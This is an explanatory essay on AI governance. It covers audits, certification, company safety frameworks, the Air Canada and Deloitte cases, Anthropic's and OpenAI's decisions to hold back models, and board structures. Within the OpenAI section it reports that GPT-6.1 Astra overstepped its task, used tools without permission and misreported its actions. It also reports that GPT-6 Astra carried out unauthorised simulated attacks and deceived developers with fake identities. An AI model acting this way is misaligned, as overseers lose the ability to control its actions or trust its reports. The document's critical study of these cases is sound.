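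Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. At the scoping stage, it seems to pose little danger beyond annoying customers, but mapping shows that it may fail people with autism or people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces, make the automatic trigger optional, and then launch. The second product screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child dead. After this audit, the company might delay or cancel the project.

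Raji and colleagues say that an audit should be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and that slowing down is critical when the stakes are high. But the auditors share an interest with the company that employs them, and the procedure does not set an acceptable failure rate. The procedure also starts from a system's intended use, so it has the same difficulty with general models as the audits BCS proposed. The two examples show how to carry out an audit, but because they are invented, they can't show how often managers would accept a recommendation to cancel.

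### NIST, ISO and what a certificate shows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and responsibilities. "Map" means setting out what a system is for and whom it could harm, "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "Manage" means deciding what to do about them, including whether to go ahead with the system. NIST does not mention internal audit, but Schuett thinks its call for "periodic review of the risk management process" describes the same job.

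An outside body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. To qualify, the company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess both the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It must also run internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct the faults it finds. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, within the limits of the law.

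A certificate shows that an organisation has processes for governing AI, not that any particular product is safe. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, contrast this with the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log. The EU has not recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as sufficient proof that a high-risk system complies. In the earlier hospital case, a certified hospital would have had a procedure for assessing its dosing assistant, but the assistant could still have mistaken pounds for kilograms.

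Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a start-up that already held the certificate. After certification, the company's to-do list still included telling the development team about its ISO/IEC 42001 risk management, even though only about ten people worked in development and related roles.

### How responsible-AI staff fare

Many companies employ people to find and reduce the harm their AI might do. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people in industry who did this work. Their most common complaints were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and misaligned incentives. Decision-makers tended to act only under outside pressure. At a workshop on the early results, participants recommended giving people at several levels of a company the ability to veto.

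For Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the puzzle was why companies with public ethics principles changed so little in practice. They held 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Colleagues usually welcomed the ethics staff and agreed with their aims, but three things got in the way:

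- Product launches came first, so managers were liable to ignore a concern that might delay one.
- Companies rewarded results they could measure, and it is hard to measure a harm that did not happen.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on.

Without formal authority, the ethics staff had to rely on persuasion, and they took a personal risk whenever they raised a serious problem. The risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, whom the work was often supposed to protect. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviews show how these obstacles work but not how common they are. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

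A veto would help with some of this. In the email example, the risk team could have held the release when it found the 12% failure rate, and the chief executive would have had to overrule the team openly instead of doing nothing. But employees who fear for their jobs may not use a veto, especially against a manager who sets their budget.

*Engaged AI Governance* tested a less demanding remedy, involving the engineers. Jarvers, one of the researchers, was also the start-up's AI governance officer. In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes turning 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act into practical tasks. The company's leaders thought they could spare no more time than that.

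Some of the legal requirements matched what the team's engineers already wanted. Automatic logging, for instance, fitted their plan for a tool to trace errors that customers reported. The product already met others, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. But the engineers saw technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as paperwork with little value for the product, or could not tell what the law required of them. This is a problem for internal audit, which depends heavily on such records.

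Some participants ended up with a better opinion of regulation, and one had begun to see governance "less like a necessary evil". Even so, seven of the eight agreed afterwards that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources. Their agreement on this point is more convincing than their praise, because the survey was run by a colleague and was about that colleague's own project. The researchers followed the work for only eight weeks, so nobody knows whether the enthusiasm lasted.

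Malone-Gawu (2025) found similar evidence elsewhere in interviews with nine AI practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation on bias. The practitioners described pressure for speed, and many said their organisations did little to enforce ethical standards.

### Companies that use generative AI

A deployer can decide what its staff may use a model for and who checks the output, even though it cannot change how someone else trained the model. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* in March and April 2026. The practitioners worked in fields including banking, defence, telecommunications and government, and most of the discussion concerned AI in software development.

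One bank required a human in the loop for every AI system. Its engineering lead nevertheless described a significant problem with "shadow IT", tools that staff use without approval. Employees were copying AI-generated content into their work without recording where it came from. Although a human was in the loop, the next person to handle the document could not tell which parts needed checking.

At a national government's digital service, the platform lead estimated that about 94% of development staff used generative AI every day before the organisation had written its policies. The lead compared the situation to the "wild west". But the team had made its own rule that the model must never see real personal data, and its software masked that data before the model received it. This safeguard doesn't rely on every employee remembering a policy, but it protects only data that passes through the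 software. It wouldn't protect a citizen's file that someone pasted into a chatbot on a personal phone.

Several interviewees said that AI was producing work faster than people could review it. Some worried that junior engineers who relied on AI would never learn enough to spot its mistakes. A telecommunications architect suggested having one AI system write the code and another write the checks, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only people to test their own programs.

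An engineering consultant in the energy sector recalled that colleagues gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. It went off course after the third obstacle, and an automatic kill switch stopped it. The vehicle may not have used generative AI, but the incident shows why a company needs safeguards that work even when staff ignore procedure.

Bosch and colleagues chose a varied group of interviewees, partly through professional contacts, and generally spoke to one person per organisation. Their study is good evidence that daily practice can differ from written policy, but it does not measure how much unapproved use there is.

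### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned whether a company could deny responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew at the normal price and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused to refund it.

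Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

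Under the three lines model, a product manager at Air Canada should have been responsible for the risk that the chatbot would contradict the policy page. Risk staff could have tested the chatbot with customers' most common questions about refunds, and auditors could have checked that someone repeated the test whenever a fare rule changed. The tribunal held the airline responsible to the customer, but its decisions do not bind other courts. The C$812 award was also far less than such testing would cost, so it gives airlines little financial reason to test. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and it may not have been generative AI.

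### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia had to correct a report that had cost the Australian government about A$440,000. The employment department had commissioned the report to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. After the department published it in July, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

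A corrected version appeared in October, with a new disclosure that the team had used a generative AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It did not say publicly that AI had caused the errors, and the department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The refund gave Deloitte a financial reason to check more carefully, but only because an outsider with the right expertise happened to read the footnotes. The consultants could have found the errors sooner by looking up each source. A senior colleague could have checked a sample before signing off the report, and the department could have done the same before paying. If the team had disclosed early that it had used AI, the senior colleague and the department would have known where to look. None of these checks required technical knowledge of AI, since a reviewer could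 have searched a library catalogue for the invented works and found none of them.

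## Company safety frameworks and decisions to hold back a model

Once a model is finished and customers are waiting, a company is poorly placed to decide how much danger to accept, so frontier developers write some of their rules in advance. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic adopted the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, six months after the pause letter. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

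### From a dangerous capability to a decision

A framework starts from a specific way a model could cause a catastrophe. One example, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is someone with an undergraduate science degree using a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. A company then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it wants stronger protection. Anthropic's threshold for this danger is a model that can "significantly help" such a person, so its staff have to judge how much help is significant.

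Next, staff test the model. They might ask two groups of biology graduates to plan a harmless procedure that needs similar skills, give only one group the model, and compare the results. If the model may have crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous requests, rewards people who find ways around them, and applies access controls to trusted users whom it exempts. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against theft. Someone then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits and decides whether to go ahead. Finally, the company publishes its reasoning. Anthropic does this in a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages removed.

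Other thresholds are much harder to apply. Anthropic worries about models that automate AI research, because all the other dangers could then develop very quickly. It will consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, the gain is ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9, so the threshold would be a gain of about 81-fold in a single year.

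Anthropic has rewritten this test twice since February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The July version settles a case that the company's staff had been debating, in which progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI is doing a great deal of the work, because the overall pace has not risen.

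In late 2026 the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's own contribution explained much of the change. This estimate resembles Anthropic's threshold but differs from it in two ways. METR compared progress with the previous year's, while Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic's threshold also covers capabilities as a whole, not just well-specified tasks. It is up to Anthropic to determine whether these differences keep it below the threshold. Crossing it would bring extra obligations.

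### Who decides and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, internal experts write the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission.

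If the company wants to go ahead largely because other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This extra check is sensible because almost any company in a race could use the same argument.

Anthropic must also obtain an outside review if a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewer. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a model, and they normally receive the report after the chief executive has approved it. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether its decisions were good.

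Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a staff Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal governance councils decide whether the case for a model's safety is good enough.

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
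| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, and sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Internal governance councils | Nobody outside Google |

None of the three frameworks gives an outsider the power to hold back a model. They differ mainly in how separate the people who decide are from the people who want to launch. OpenAI's advisers, much like the risk staff in the three lines model, can record an objection before the leaders decide, but the leaders can reject it.

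### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. This condition depended on Anthropic's own readiness, regardless of what other companies were doing.

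In October 2024 Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of the rules around it. It now allowed six months of accumulated improvements to a model before repeating its full tests, up from three. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and the danger level. Models that could copy themselves and survive without human help had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but now triggered only further testing. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes. It said, for instance, that the three-month schedule had pushed staff into frequent testing when they could have been improving the tests.

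Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current one. In May, it decided that its third security level did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the most likely route to the harms in question. Eight days later it put that level into effect for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. The argument about insiders may be right, but narrowing the requirement just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

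In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued in version 3.0 of its safety framework that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one stopped while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so the commitment was never tested. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

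The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports on its progress towards them, but describes these as "not hard commitments". Three narrower promises depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model over the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead.
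- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to automating research, and one rival is careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because of the careless rival. The third does not require a delay, so Anthropic has promised only to explain itself in the race that people who want a pause fear most. In April it added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but this leaves the choice with the company.

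In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the February revision the most significant so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

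Anthropic can reply that it always described the policy as a living document and published each change. It has also strengthened some of the checks, introducing the Risk Reports in February and giving the trust its powers over outside review in April. So outsiders now learn more about Anthropic's decisions than under the old policy, but they have less reason to expect that a bad result will stop the company. A promise to pause is useful to other people mainly if they can rely on it when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic's board can change the policy at any time after consulting the trust.

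### OpenAI's cancelled release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and went ahead with the launch.

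OpenAI planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to handle tasks with less human help. On 28 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had not quite met the company's safety standard.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, notes that the newspaper did not identify the evaluations. Jain said the model did not stay within the task it had permission to do and did not accurately report what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model used outside tools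 and services for purposes beyond its task without asking.

These faults are more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to draft an email to a supplier, and the assistant also sends it. If the assistant reports this, the manager can apologise to the supplier and restrict the assistant's access. If the assistant reports that it only wrote a draft, the manager has no reason to check, and the assistant may do the same again.

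They are also faults in how a model behaves, whereas the main thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern what a model can do. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra even though it reached the highest cybersecurity threshold, but held back its successor because that model was less trustworthy. A developer that looked only for dangerous abilities could have missed the problem.

It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but Kanchwala, Gangwar and Ray attribute it to OpenAI as a whole. Under the framework, the company's leaders would normally decide, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. An outsider would need to know whether the leaders accepted or overruled the group's recommendation, because a company whose safety staff win such arguments is more likely to hold back the next bad model.

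The cancellation had a cost, although nobody has estimated it. It came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company could have announced the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers the suspicion that OpenAI wanted attention and was making its technology sound powerful to get it. A publicity stunt is less likely because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

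But customers waited two months at most for a newer model. OpenAI said that it would use the same base model for future versions while it worked on the faults, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The release date alone does not show whether OpenAI fixed the faults. To show that, the company would have to publish both models' scores on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on.

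Holding back a new model does little about faults in one that people already use. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market when OpenAI cancelled its successor. The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but the institute still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets that it stated were real.

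After security incidents involving its internal agents, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. The company says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The pause was closer to what the 2023 letter had asked for than a cancelled launch, because it affected training. But it came only after the kind of failure that a safety framework is supposed to prevent.

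### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until January. The company had decided that its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as people intend, and its security were not yet good enough for the next generation. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it had not made enough progress on safety by January.

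None of the three promises in the policy clearly required the delay. The first requires a clear lead, but Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic seems to have delayed because its leaders thought it was right. That makes the decision a more impressive sign of their intentions, but a less useful guide to what the company will do under other leaders or in a closer race.

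Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, if it did nothing else useful in those six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from a model built by the AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group. The median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, so every two or three weeks without pretraining postpones them by about one day. The effect is so small because other useful work continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

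Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate is also the median of a wide range of possible results, and nobody can yet check it against events. Even so, the true delay would have to be five times the estimate to reach two weeks. The estimate measures only time, though. The six weeks could be worth far more than a three-day delay if Anthropic used them to make its weights much harder to steal, and outsiders would have to judge that by the security work Anthropic completed.

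Under a second measure in the same essay, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research into making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate a 37-day delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent because both come from the same group's forecasting model.

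In September, Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 37 days are about a tenth of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver should stop. The comparison assumes that the edge is close and that other cars would not overtake. Amodei's case for continuing depends on rejecting the second assumption.

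A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Neither reader can check this from outside the company, but Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September, who could compare the training schedule before and after the decision.

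Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and its price was volatile. It does count against the idea that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

### How often companies keep voluntary promises

Two well-known cases from a single autumn may not be typical. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at a larger set of promises. From July 2023, the Biden administration arranged eight commitments with sixteen companies, such as testing models before release, protecting weights and sharing information about risks. The researchers broke each commitment down into specific criteria and scored each company on its public disclosures.

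The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company could also score well by publishing a lot about mediocre practices. The low scores still matter, because a promise gives outsiders little protection if they can't tell whether the company has kept it.

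The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts give companies letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. The institute chose the criteria and campaigns for slower development, so the criteria should be treated with some caution, although the experts did the grading. Grading companies in several areas also involves more judgment than checking which promises they kept.

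The promises Wang and colleagues measured mostly require some staff time and openness, whereas a promise to stop training could make a company lose its lead. A company that publishes its test results on schedule may still break a promise that requires a greater sacrifice, so a score of 83% on the first kind of promise should not be taken as an 83% chance of keeping the second.

### Restraint at the company's discretion

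The events of 2026 suggest that commercial companies will sometimes slow down voluntarily. OpenAI gave up a launch on the eve of its own conference, and Anthropic delayed an expensive training run without an incident forcing it to. Neither company waited for a treaty or an antitrust waiver. Employees tested the models or the safeguards and found them inadequate, and their leaders acted, which is how supporters of internal responsibility say it should work.

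Yet both companies could expect to remain among the leading developers. OpenAI had a replacement on sale within two months, and Anthropic continued its research. Neither case shows what a company would do if the safe choice meant letting a rival take the lead for a year. The best evidence is Anthropic's revision of its policy, in which it declined to promise a unilateral pause under those conditions.

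Jackson credits OpenAI for the cancellation but thinks a private company should not be making such decisions. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, its rivals may not.

Anthropic and OpenAI partly support taking the final judgment on safety away from the company that built the model. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. OpenAI has proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before they exceed agreed levels of capability, but it has not specified where the first level should be or how a developer would meet the requirement.

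An outside authority would face the same difficulty as companies do now, because the tests are immature and many results are open to argument. Lifland expects disputes when officials block a model and sees no way to avoid them. Lifland would still give governments that power, because a company weighing the risks and benefits of its own product cannot be trusted to put the public first.

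## Boards, ownership and the personal accountability of executives

As long as no outside authority can block a model's release, the company's board of directors has the final say. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, demand any document or test result, and overrule managers to stop a release.

Part-time directors have to work to learn more than managers tell them. Suppose a chief executive reports that a new model passed its safety tests. A doubtful director can ask to see the failures, question the head of safety without the chief executive in the room, or propose paying outside experts to repeat the tests. If the board then orders a delay and the chief executive ignores it, the board can dismiss the chief executive as a last resort.

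Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an essay on the company's own structure, describes what usually pushes American boards to put stockholders' financial interests first. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

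Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

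This protects a board that delays a profitable model, because investors will find it hard to sue over the lost profit, but it does much less to force a board to delay one. Under the Delaware statute, directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Only stockholders can sue them for striking the wrong balance, so somebody harmed by a model cannot. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. A wealthy investor who cared about safety could bring such a case, but would probably lose unless the directors had a conflict of interest or had hardly considered the matter.

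Anthropic concedes in its essay that the law lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Both companies therefore added to the basic corporate form.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit business to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and investors, including Microsoft, could not vote on their appointment, so on paper the board had unusual freedom to put safety before profit.

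On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company keeping its value. Altman was back within four days, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

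The board had the right to make the dismissal, and no court overturned it. But if nearly all the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to build or test its models, while the same people continued their work at Microsoft. The board had also given the staff only a vague reason for the dismissal, so it had little chance of persuading them.

Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 is limited evidence about what happens when a board makes a safety decision. An independent review commissioned by OpenAI later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board that published alarming test results and delayed one model might keep much of its staff, but if it didn't, it would face the same threat of mass resignation.

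### The restructuring of 2025

The crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it could not simply do so because state attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

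Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, worked with her. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation. A year after the review began, the two officials let the plan go ahead on conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these conditions, and the California Attorney General (2025) set them out in a signed agreement.

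The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and may not balance it against stockholders' interests as they usually would. This duty is much stricter than that of Anthropic's directors.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety.

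Outsiders have some means of enforcing these arrangements. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission or giving up the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, counted the mission-only duty and the committee's powers as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

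The agreement has gaps, though. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's permission. The attorney general and OpenAI can end the agreement at any time by mutual consent, so a later attorney general could agree to drop it. Only two of the nonprofit's directors, one of them Kolter, have to stay off the company's board. The rest can serve on both, so the nonprofit board overseeing the company may be made up largely of the company's own directors. California's remedy for this overlap is annual training on the directors' duties, given partly by the company's chief compliance officer.

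The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever made the business follow its values. This is a little unfair to the old board, which did try in 2023, but it is a reasonable worry about the new one, whose members know what happened to their predecessors. The power to halt a release would mean more if the committee had publicly used it against managers' wishes, and OpenAI does not credit the committee with the decision in its account of the cancelled GPT-6.1 release.

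In 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors undid the board's decision in four days. In 2025, two state attorneys general used their legal authority to make the company abandon its original plan, and employees could not stop them by threatening to leave. But the attorneys general had that authority only because OpenAI had started as a charity. No state official has the same authority over a developer that was a business from the beginning.

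### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic has always been a business, but it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to the usual company structure. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. It owns a special share, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. They gained the right to fill these seats in stages and now fill four of the seven.

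Anthropic chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. In late 2026 there were four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was one of the original five, has left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

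The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors, who can then overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

The trust has a majority on the board only if the trustees fill their seats. One of the four directors they had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in October. For those five months, the board was evenly split between three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that, under the charter at the time, the chief executive would normally break a tie.

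Sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and included this override as a "failsafe". The required majorities rose as the trust gained seats. An override is sensible for an untested design, since trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct them if they governed badly. But outsiders could not check the terms. loops found no such override in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

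### What the share listing altered

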